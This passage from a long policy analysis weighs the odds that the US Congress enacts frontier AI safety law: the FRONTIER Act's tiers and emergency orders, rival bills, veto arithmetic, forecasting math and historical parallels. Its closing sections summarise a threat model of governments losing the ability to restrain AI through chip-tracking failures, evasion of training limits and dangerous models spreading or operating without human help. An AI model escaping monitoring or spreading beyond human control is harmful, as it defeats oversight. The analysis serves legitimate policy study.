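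The law does show how quickly Congress can move when the president wants a deal, since the compromise became law nine weeks after its text was released. Senate negotiators had worked on it for most of the two-year Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), and they released the compromise text on 30 September. The Senate passed it 63 to 32 on 19 November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

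Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a more popular bill on the same subject that failed. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. It passed the House 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats were able to block it because it had only 57 of the 60 supporters it needed.

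The annual defence bill is the last realistic chance for an AI measure this year. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The final text, which is likely to include the chip-export bills, had not passed by 4 December. There is a precedent, since the previous year's bill included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But those provisions covered only the government's own use of AI, so they put no duties on developers.

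### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed frontier safety bill in the House. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for the most powerful models became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July.

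The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The thresholds come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months and include those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities, uses and risks; report critical safety incidents |
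| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess safety continuously |

Under the FRONTIER Act's spending test, a start-up that has raised billions but sold little could count as a large developer. It would not face the heavier duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue.

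The top tier also goes further than Illinois's audits, which check whether a company has followed its own framework. The outside organisation would have to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use those benefits to justify a large risk. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements, which might tighten the standard.

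If the outside organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make a new finding each time to renew it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the summary doesn't exempt tests from "loss of control", so a developer would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

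The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Covering dangerous models trained with less computing power would therefore take a new act of Congress.

### Why does the November rewrite matter?

The July version would have set a ceiling on state rules by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. States would have kept their general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI. The June draft had gone further, with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's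 objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

That ceiling would have come with some gains for safety. The federal daily fines are far larger than those in the state laws, and none of the three states can order a developer to stop using a model. But states would have lost the ability to add rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

Trahan's outline of 19 November makes the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

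A federal floor, which leaves more protective state laws in place, can be hard to apply. Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents faster than the federal law does but fines them less for failing to. It is then unclear whether the state law is "more protective", a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Courts will have to decide unless the final text of the federal law makes the answer clear.

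The larger problem is political. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Trahan said it gave developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Companies would get that standard in return for accepting audits. If the federal law set only a floor, they would take on the federal duties and keep the state ones. The trade group CCIA claims overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, but it shows how much the industry wants a ceiling. Some companies that would have accepted the July bill may prefer no bill to the new one.

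The rewrite therefore makes the law less likely to pass, though more valuable if it does. It could also be a starting position for negotiation, and Democrats might later offer a partial or temporary ceiling in return for Republican votes and the president's signature.

### What are the rival proposals?

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main frontier safety proposals call for someone outside an AI company to examine its models, but they differ on who that should be.

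The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model. Those who released one without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which lets a company release a model without asking the government first.

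The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead assign reviews to the National Security Agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to check whether each covered model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

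Senator Maria Cantwell has published six principles rather than a bill, but her proposal may be the most important because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She wants enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Crowell & Moring say her framework would require developers to report, among other things, dangerous hacking abilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over agents.

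Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer whose AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. It would not require new inspectors, but lawsuits would come after the harm had occurred.

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. In December, the Associated Press reported no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill. Both accounts could be right, because members may agree that developers should report accidents but disagree about which agency should receive the reports. The choice of agency also affects which congressional committees oversee the work.

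### Can Democrats pass a law without the president?

The US will almost certainly not pass a binding federal law on AI risk in the next few years. The table uses Lau and colleagues' 1 December count and assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
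| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

Three House seats were still undecided in that count. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 31, but that would hardly matter because an override is harder in the Senate. Every Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed, and some will vote no because Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes on AI.

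The importance of the Senate's 60-vote rule depends on the president. If Trump opposes a bill, its supporters need 67 senators to override his veto. If he supports it, finding four Republican senators should be fairly easy. The new majority could abolish the filibuster, but that wouldn't get a bill past a hostile president. Budget bills can also avoid the filibuster, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and that would rule out most safety duties.

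An override would need a much larger Republican revolt than any so far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three House Republicans among the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors, and they signed on to the version with a ceiling. Hawley is one of the 11 senators needed. Republicans did defy the White House's allies on state AI laws in 2025, but voting to leave the states alone is easier than voting for new federal duties over a veto.

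A law before January 2029 will probably need Trump's signature, and the most plausible way to get it is to attach the text to a bill he wants. Congress will probably pass defence bills in late 2027 and late 2028. There may be an earlier opening, because government funding runs out after 11 December and negotiators were discussing an extension into late March. An extension would give the new Congress a must-pass bill within three months of taking office, though it would have little time to settle the fight over state laws.

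Another way is to offer Trump something he has already asked for. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That framework asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of this reduces severe risk, so Democrats would have to demand safety rules in exchange for supporting the rest. Starting with the outside audits that the White House has already told developers to arrange might work better. Trump could sign a law requiring those audits and claim it as his own policy.

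### How often do bills like these become law?

About 2% of the bills and joint resolutions introduced in the three Congresses from 2019 to 2024 became law, or roughly 980 of 46,000. AI bills have become law at a similar rate, at 14 of the 558 in Le and colleagues' collection.

The 2% figure understates a serious proposal's chances. Members introduce many bills to make a point, or introduce the same idea several times. Leaders also move text from one bill to another, so an idea can become law while its original bill fails. Illinois did this with SB 315, and the Senate did it with the permitting law, putting its text into H.R. 2347, a bill on other subjects that the House had already passed.

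Technology bills that had broad support are a better comparison, and their record is discouraging. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national data privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency, but the bill never got a floor vote, partly because Californians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but did not pass the House.

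The privacy bill is the closest parallel. It went through the committee that now has the FRONTIER Act, and it failed over the same question of whether federal law should prevent states from setting stricter rules. The comparison may understate the odds of an AI law, since no privacy incident was as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face. But more than four years after that committee vote, the United States still has no comprehensive privacy law.

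Successful bills can also take longer than their official dates suggest. Sponsors introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 and had to reintroduce it in January 2025 because a new Congress had convened. Trump signed it that May, four months after the second introduction and 11 months after the first. The FRONTIER Act will likewise expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If Trahan reintroduces it that month and Congress includes it in the next defence bill, it could become law in December 2027, about 18 months after the first draft. Its three main sets of regulations would be due 180 days later, in mid-2028, and audits would presumably follow some time after that.

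### What could the president do without Congress?

The president could impose some duties on developers without a new statute by using the existing powers below. No court has tested how far most of them apply to frontier AI.

| Existing power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report large training runs and safety tests | Weak basis for stopping a model; Congress has to keep renewing the act |
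| Export controls | Restrict chips, and perhaps models, going abroad | Little effect on what American companies do at home |
| Consumer protection law | Penalise a company that misleads customers about safety | A company can avoid trouble by promising less |
| Federal purchasing | Require safety tests before the government buys a model | Covers only companies that want government contracts |

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for his reporting rule. The act explicitly lets the government collect information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, which makes reporting its most defensible use. Wilful refusal carries a small penalty of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law meant for defence production, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this. Using the act to halt a training run would be much riskier legally.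 Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic importance, and the act doesn't clearly mention licensing AI models.

The current administration has considered going further than Biden did. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes reports from May 2026 that officials were weighing a rule requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. But Trump's order of 2 June made the reviews voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

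For now, the president's willingness to act probably limits executive action more than the law does. That willingness can change within weeks, as it did between May and June, and another serious accident could change it back.

The FRONTIER Act would take away some of this freedom by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from a president who invented an emergency to punish a rival by restricting their model. But a president facing a real emergency could no longer rely on broader powers if the act's procedure proved too slow.

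Congress can also subpoena companies without the president's consent. According to National Law Review, senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore a request, but from January Democrats will be able to subpoena their records. Those records could reveal facts that help a bill, though a subpoena can't make a company change its safety practices.

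### What are the odds, and how much depends on the wording?

Several forecasting platforms have asked different questions about whether the United States will regulate AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about 2025. Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet money on events, have listed contracts on a law before 2027. A question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, also counts executive orders, so an order from the president could be enough for a yes.

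Averaging the answers would make no sense. The contracts for a law before 2027 also close days before the new Congress convenes, so even an accurate price would be almost no guide to 2027 or 2028. Prices near zero are less reliable as well, because few traders bother to correct them. A trader who thinks a 4% chance should be 1% has to tie up money until the deadline to earn a few cents on the dollar. When little money is at stake, a handful of bets can move the price.

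The table shows how much the wording matters. The chances are rough judgements based on the evidence above, not market prices.

| What has to happen by the end of 2028 | Position on 4 December 2026 | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| The president signs an order on frontier AI | Signed 2 June 2026 | 100% |
| Congress passes any law that deals with AI | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 100% |
| Congress tightens controls on AI chip exports | Three bills cleared for the defence bill | 85% |
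| Congress makes frontier developers report serious incidents, with penalties | Bills only | 35% |
| Congress also requires independent audits or tests | Bills only | 25% |
| Congress lets an agency stop a dangerous model | Bills only | 15% |
| Congress pauses advanced AI development | Bill only | 2% |

The 35% estimate for an incident-reporting law depends mostly on whether a major AI accident or attack occurs, meaning one that kills people or does billions of dollars of damage. Suppose there is a 30% chance of one by the end of 2028, and the chance of a law is 60% if it happens and 25% if it doesn't. The total is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 35%.

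The 25% is the most debatable number here. It is more than ten times the base rate for bills because this proposal has sponsors in both parties, a likely committee chair who wants something similar, and two more defence bills it could be attached to. It is well below half because of the president and the dispute over state laws. Someone who thinks Trump will never sign might put it at 10%, which lowers the total to 25%, while someone who expects him to accept safety rules in exchange for a national standard might say 40%, which raises the total to 46%.

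The National Law Review is more pessimistic, at least about ambitious laws. It says comprehensive legislation may not pass before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident, and it gives children's online safety and chip controls the best odds. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt frontier AI development, told Associated Press that opposition to regulation will "break dramatically" once it starts to give way. He has an obvious interest in saying so. The permitting law is better evidence that Congress can suddenly agree, but Trump wanted that law. If Obernolte, who shares Trump's party and his preference for a national standard, puts his name on Trahan's new text, that will be an early sign that Trump might want this one too.

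## What do near-term odds say about the long run?

Congress may be unlikely to act this year but likely to act within a decade. How likely depends on why it is unlikely to act this year. The long-run outcome also depends on more than whether a law passes, because a first law can make later ones easier or harder to pass, companies can weaken it afterward, and AI may change so much that a late law no longer works.

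### How do small yearly chances add up?

Suppose a law has a 10% chance of passing each year until it passes. The chance that it fails five years running is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that it passes within five years is 41%. Over ten years the chance is 65%. Someone who forecast each year separately would predict failure every time, even though the law will probably pass within the decade.

This calculation assumes that the yearly chance is 10% and stays there. But an analyst who says 10% may be averaging two possibilities. The law might face ordinary opposition that could give way in any year, or a lasting obstacle, such as an industry strong enough to block every bill. If the two cases are equally likely, and the yearly chance is 20% in the first and zero in the second, the first-year chance is still 10%. But the ten-year chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%, and the chance stays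 below 50% however long the period.

| Years from the start | Chance of a law by then, constant 10% | Chance of a law by then, two kinds of world | Next year's chance if there is still no law, two kinds of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 2% |

The last column falls, even though the yearly chance never changes in either kind of world, because each year without a law makes it more likely that we live in the kind where no law can pass. After five such years, the probability that we are in the 20% world falls from 50% to 25%, so the chance of a law in the next year is a quarter of 20%, or 5%.

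The same thing happens with any lasting uncertainty about the yearly chance, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is a convex function of *p*. Averaging over several possible values of *p* gives a higher chance of *n* failures than using the average *p*. Uncertainty that starts afresh every year has no such effect. If a coin toss each January decided whether that year's chance was 20% or zero, the ten-year chance would be 65% again. The long-run odds therefore depend on how long an obstacle will last. One president's opposition lasts a few years, while a split between the parties could last for decades.

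The difference is large even for the most likely of the federal safety laws. A law that makes frontier developers report serious incidents has roughly a 35% chance of passing by the end of 2028. If the chance stayed the same in each later two-year period, it would reach 88% by the end of 2036. If there is a 25% chance that a lasting obstacle rules the law out, the same 35% implies a 72% chance by the end of 2036, and if there is a 50% chance of such an obstacle, it implies 50%. Market forecasts can't settle which of these is right because the contracts close too soon.

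### What should a failed session teach an analyst?

The more likely a law was to pass by a given date if it could pass at all, the more we learn when it doesn't. A law that lets an agency stop a dangerous model has perhaps a 15% chance of passing by the end of 2028. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some lasting obstacle rules this law out. The law then has a 30% chance of passing by that date if no such obstacle exists. If it doesn't pass, the probability that it was ever possible falls from 50% to 41%, a small change for two years of waiting.

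A failure under better conditions should change the analyst's mind much more. In a later Congress with a willing president and friendly majorities, the law might have a 75% chance of passing if it is possible at all. If it failed there, the analyst's probability that it is possible would drop from 50% to 20%. The national privacy bill of 2022 failed under roughly those conditions.

The cause of a failure also matters. A veto in 2027 would come from a president who leaves office in January 2029, so it would be weak evidence about the 2030s. A bill that failed because Congress couldn't agree on whether to override state laws would be a worse sign, because that dispute has no end date. An analyst also shouldn't count ten failed bills in one Congress as ten separate failures if the same president stopped them all.

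Near misses are harder to interpret. After Sandy Hook, a gun bill fell only six votes short, yet Congress took almost ten years to pass a narrower law. A close vote suggests that a law is possible, but not that the next attempt will come soon.

### Will the yearly chance rise or fall?

So far we have assumed that the yearly chance stays constant within each world, but real conditions change. If it starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a year, the ten-year chance is 79%. If it falls by a point a year, the ten-year chance is 43%. A one-point change is far too small to notice from one session to the next.

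Turnover in office is the most predictable reason for the odds to rise. From 2028 to 2036, the United States will hold five congressional elections and at least one new president will take office. When the current president opposes binding rules, a new one is more likely to raise the odds than lower them, though the new one could be even more hostile to regulation. Visible harm could also raise the odds, and a serious accident is more likely over ten years than over two. Stronger AI systems might raise them even without an accident, because legislators who use these systems will find the warnings easier to believe.

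But stronger systems also make AI more valuable. Companies that earn more can spend more on lobbying, and people who rely on AI for work, medical advice or companionship will resist anything that seems to threaten it. A few large employers and a few million devoted users may be enough to make legislators cautious, even if most people don't oppose regulation.

Polarisation works differently because it mostly affects when a law can pass. In 1990 the Senate passed stronger clean air rules by 89 votes to 11. By 2022 the parties were so divided over the environment that the largest climate law in American history got no Republican votes, and Democrats could pass it only because budget bills can't be filibustered. Congress probably can't pass AI safety duties that way. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, the yearly chance of a law passing could be close to zero except in the rare years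 when one party has the presidency, the House and 60 senators, or abolishes the filibuster.

The chance of a US law probably rises in 2029 because the present veto goes away. After that, it is much less clear whether the chance will rise or fall. A 70% or so chance that the incident-reporting law is enacted by the end of 2036 seems reasonable, though someone who gives more weight to the industry's growing influence could defend 55%.

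### Why do early choices sometimes stick?

Those percentages cover only the passage of a first law, but its contents may affect what governments can do afterwards. Political scientists call this path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Paul Pierson (2000) complained that the term often means little more than that history matters. He used it only for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative gets harder.

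Pierson explains this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red could end up almost anywhere, but it changes less with each draw as the urn fills. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two-thirds, while the thousandth changes the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A small accident early on can therefore affect the outcome more than a large effort later.

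He thinks politics is especially prone to this. A bad law has no competitor that can drive it out, as a bad product can have in a market. Changing course hurts politicians now, while the benefits arrive after they have left office. And legislators who expect to lose power may deliberately make their laws hard to change, even for themselves. This is a problem for AI laws, whose thresholds and definitions need regular updating. A law's sponsors will want to leave the next administration less discretion the more they distrust it.

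American cigarette labels show how a weak rule can become hard to replace. In 1965 Congress required a mild one-line warning on packets and barred the states from requiring any other, a ban that still applies. Tobacco companies had lobbied for the single line and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a later version of the law also blocked some lawsuits accusing the companies of failing to warn smokers. That protection gave the industry a reason to defend the law.

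A federal ceiling on state AI rules could work the same way. Companies would organise their compliance around it, state enforcement offices would lose staff, and anyone wanting stricter rules would have to get them through Congress. Governments can sometimes change paths, and Pierson mentions Britain's move to metric units, but he says the main difficulty there was getting everyone to switch at once, and that switching itself was fairly cheap.

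His theory explains the past better than it predicts which of today's choices will last. Nobody can predict the final mix in the urn from the first few draws, and a legislator usually can't tell whether a choice is the first draw or the thousandth. AI laws have also changed easily so far, as when Europe delayed its own rules, which suggests few companies or officials depend on them yet.

### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

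Powers that a government takes in a crisis often survive it, at least in part. The economist Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), called this the ratchet effect and used it to explain how the American government became so large. In his account, government grows at its normal rate, expands suddenly in a crisis, runs its new programmes for a while and then cuts some of them. It ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis.

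The expansion happens because a crisis changes how interest groups bargain. In normal times each group blocks the others' proposals, which Higgs (2009) compares to a logjam in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*. When the public demands action, the groups can in effect agree to drop their objections so that each gets the policy it wants most. Afterwards, those who gained from the new programmes fight harder to keep them than they did to get them. Officials may also find a new purpose for an old agency. President Nixon set up the Federal Energy Office to deal with the 1973 oil crisis. Congress established its successor by law the next year, and by 1977 that agency had become part of a permanent Department of Energy. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal now want that department to test frontier AI models.

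Higgs also ranks the tools people use to exploit a crisis, from weakest to strongest: new officials, new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions. By his ranking, an AI accident that produced only a presidential directive would have little lasting effect.

There are two reasons not to rely on the ratchet. First, Higgs, a critic of big government, concentrates on programmes that lasted, but many wartime agencies closed within months of the war's end. Second, his theory is about the size of government as a whole, so any particular rule may still disappear. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is still in force, but the AI reporting duty that President Biden based on it ended on his successor's first day in office. A crisis might therefore leave the government with broad powers over AI that presidents don't use for safety, or that they use to build more AI.

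### Why do some reforms wear away?

Other laws remain law but have less effect over time. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after they passed and asked why some lasted while others were "quietly reversed or eroded away". He chose reforms meant to benefit the general public, which usually have no powerful group behind them and often have one against them. He concluded that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies, legislators and interest groups and replace it with a different one. In *How to sustain reforms* (2008), Steven Kelman draws the simpler lesson that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy.

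Airline deregulation is one of Patashnik's examples. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, which left airlines with no agency to lobby for the old system. New airlines then emerged that could not have existed under that system.

Part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform went the other way. The 2010 law told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to set position limits, which cap how large a bet one trader can hold on a commodity such as oil or wheat. Industry lawyers argued that the words "as appropriate" required the agency to show first that limits were needed. Washington Monthly's *He Who Makes the Rules* (2013) reports that the phrase had been in the agency's statutes for at least forty years without a challenge, and that the law's drafters said they had meant to require limits. A federal judge still threw out the agency's rule in 2012. The agency didn't adopt a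 lasting replacement until October 2020, ten years after Congress told it to act.

The failure required no repeal, so a count of enacted laws would have missed it. The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable to the same treatment, because its loose test for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk gives lawyers far more to argue about than two words did in 2010.

Erosion isn't certain, even when an industry is rich. Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, found that small advocacy groups opposed the financial industry much more successfully than existing theories predicted, partly by keeping public attention on reform. AI safety groups already have money and expert staff, so they may do at least as well, but they would have to keep up the effort for years after news coverage faded.

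A law is less likely to be repealed when the people it helps know that it helps them. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, recall that President Johnson expected older Americans to defend Medicare once they had it, and they did. A frontier safety law has no such group, because people who are spared a catastrophe never find out. Its most dependable defenders would probably be the auditors, who would lose business if Congress repealed it. They would have good reason to defend the audit requirement, but less reason to insist on strict audits.

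### Is California's report right about early choices?

Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California report for Governor Newsom after he vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill. One of the report's eight principles is that early choices about design and governance shape what comes later. They warn that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely."

Their main evidence is the internet. Its designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other, and researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became harder to fix as millions of people and companies joined the network.

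This is path dependence in Pierson's strict sense, since every new user made it more expensive to change the protocols. How much damage it did is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues say that the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Engineers also repaired some of the damage later. The web began without encryption, but most of its traffic is now encrypted.

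The internet is a better precedent for technical standards than for laws. If thousands of companies build their products on one protocol for communication between AI agents, a security flaw in it could last for decades. Companies don't depend on a statute's definition of an incident in that way, and a legislature can replace it in a single vote if it has the will. The tobacco label is a closer precedent for legislation, and the damage in that case came from barring states from going further.

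The threshold of 10^26 computing operations in Biden's 2023 order is one clear example of an early choice in AI policy that spread. The order is no longer in force, but all three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same number. Legislators probably copied it because it was convenient and already familiar to companies, and they could still easily drop it, as the AI Kill Switch Act does by using cost instead. So California's advisers are right that early choices influence later ones, but they give much less reason to think the state would be stuck with an imperfect first law, unless that law takes away someone's power to improve it.

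### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) describes how AI could become too hard to control, even for a government with every legal power it wanted. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is a different author from Matthew Barnett, who forecast that America would probably adopt sensible safety rules before 2035.

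Barnett defines the option to restrain AI as major governments still having "the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to see further frontier development as unacceptably risky. They wouldn't have to want restrictions today. Restraint could mean a halt, a slower pace or a safer direction for research, and Barnett thinks all three need much the same machinery.

In the system he describes, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research that made the limit easier to get round. Each country would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, provided none was already too dangerous.

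The plan focuses on training because developers are easiest to detect at that stage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. Copies are easy to make, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor far more computers, perhaps indefinitely.

Barnett lists 15 ways of losing the option, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

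| Group | What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't find, track or reliably monitor the chips | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Training limits | Developers can build dangerous models without crossing the limit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains such a model, it spreads, or it operates without human help | 3 | 0 | 0 |
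| Politics | Governments can't win support, agree on inspections or enforce a deal | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The five losses in the third column all involve knowledge or software getting out. A government can in principle reclaim chips, but it can't make researchers forget a more efficient method. The political losses look the most reversible. Barnett classes companies' influence, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement as reversible, and he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. He considers society's dependence on AI and geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China, harder to undo.

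His table also marks which losses could cause others, and this makes the reversible column less reassuring. Eight of the other 14 losses could directly lead to someone training a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse. Two of those eight, failures of chip monitoring and refusals of inspection, are in the reversible column. A government could reverse them only before someone used the gap to train such a model.

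Pierson's work suggests Barnett is too optimistic about the companies. A group that wins political power can use it to change the rules in its own favour, so its influence may be easy to reduce now but very hard to reduce in ten years.

### How strong is the argument that the window is closing?

Barnett's case is strongest for a worldwide halt with high confidence that nobody is cheating. Most of the hardware and training losses he describes matter because his plan depends on limiting computing power. He acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be relevant to rules based mainly on liability or company reports. A government also wouldn't need to find every chip in the world to stop its own largest companies, which have known addresses and thousands of employees. It might still be able to slow the developers most likely to train a dangerous model, even if it could no longer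 guarantee that nobody would.

It is very uncertain how quickly the computing limit would fail. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power, and the estimates Barnett cites for this reduction run from 3 times to 60 times a year. If a model needs 10^26 operations today, an equally capable model in two years would need about 10^25 at the slow rate and about 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. Regular updates might keep the limit useful for several years at the slow rate, but at the fast rate a law could be out of date before its first duties applied.

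He also defines a dangerous model very broadly, as any model that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. On a loose reading, this might include some models that companies already use to speed up their research. Part of the option would then already be gone, whereas on a stricter reading that loss may be years away.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and Barnett takes this as a reason to act early. But that conclusion also depends on when the point is likely to come. If it is equally likely to fall in any of the next twenty years, waiting two years brings a 10% chance of losing the option to act. If it is equally likely to fall in any of the next five, the chance is 40%. If there is an even chance that the point has already passed, both figures halve. The argument is also hard to test because, as Barnett says, governments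 may learn that they have passed the point only afterwards. But some of the conditions he worries about can be observed, and he accepts that most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres and that only a few factories make the best chips.

The ten-year odds at the start of this section are too high if the option of passing a workable law can disappear. Suppose a law restraining AI has a 10% chance of passing each year, and at the end of each year there is a 10% chance that any law passed later would be unworkable. The chance of getting a workable law within ten years is then 46% instead of 65%. This risk lowers the odds nearly as much as the lasting obstacle did in the two-worlds example.

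Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China, but he doesn't ask them to halt AI now. He calls the costs relatively small, though Higgs would expect governments to find new uses for a system for monitoring computers once it existed. Congress may soon do some of this through the chip bills cleared for the defence bill. Their sponsors want to stay ahead of China, but tracking chips and restricting chipmaking equipment would also make it easier to restrain AI later.

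## How should an analyst weigh acting now against preparing for later?

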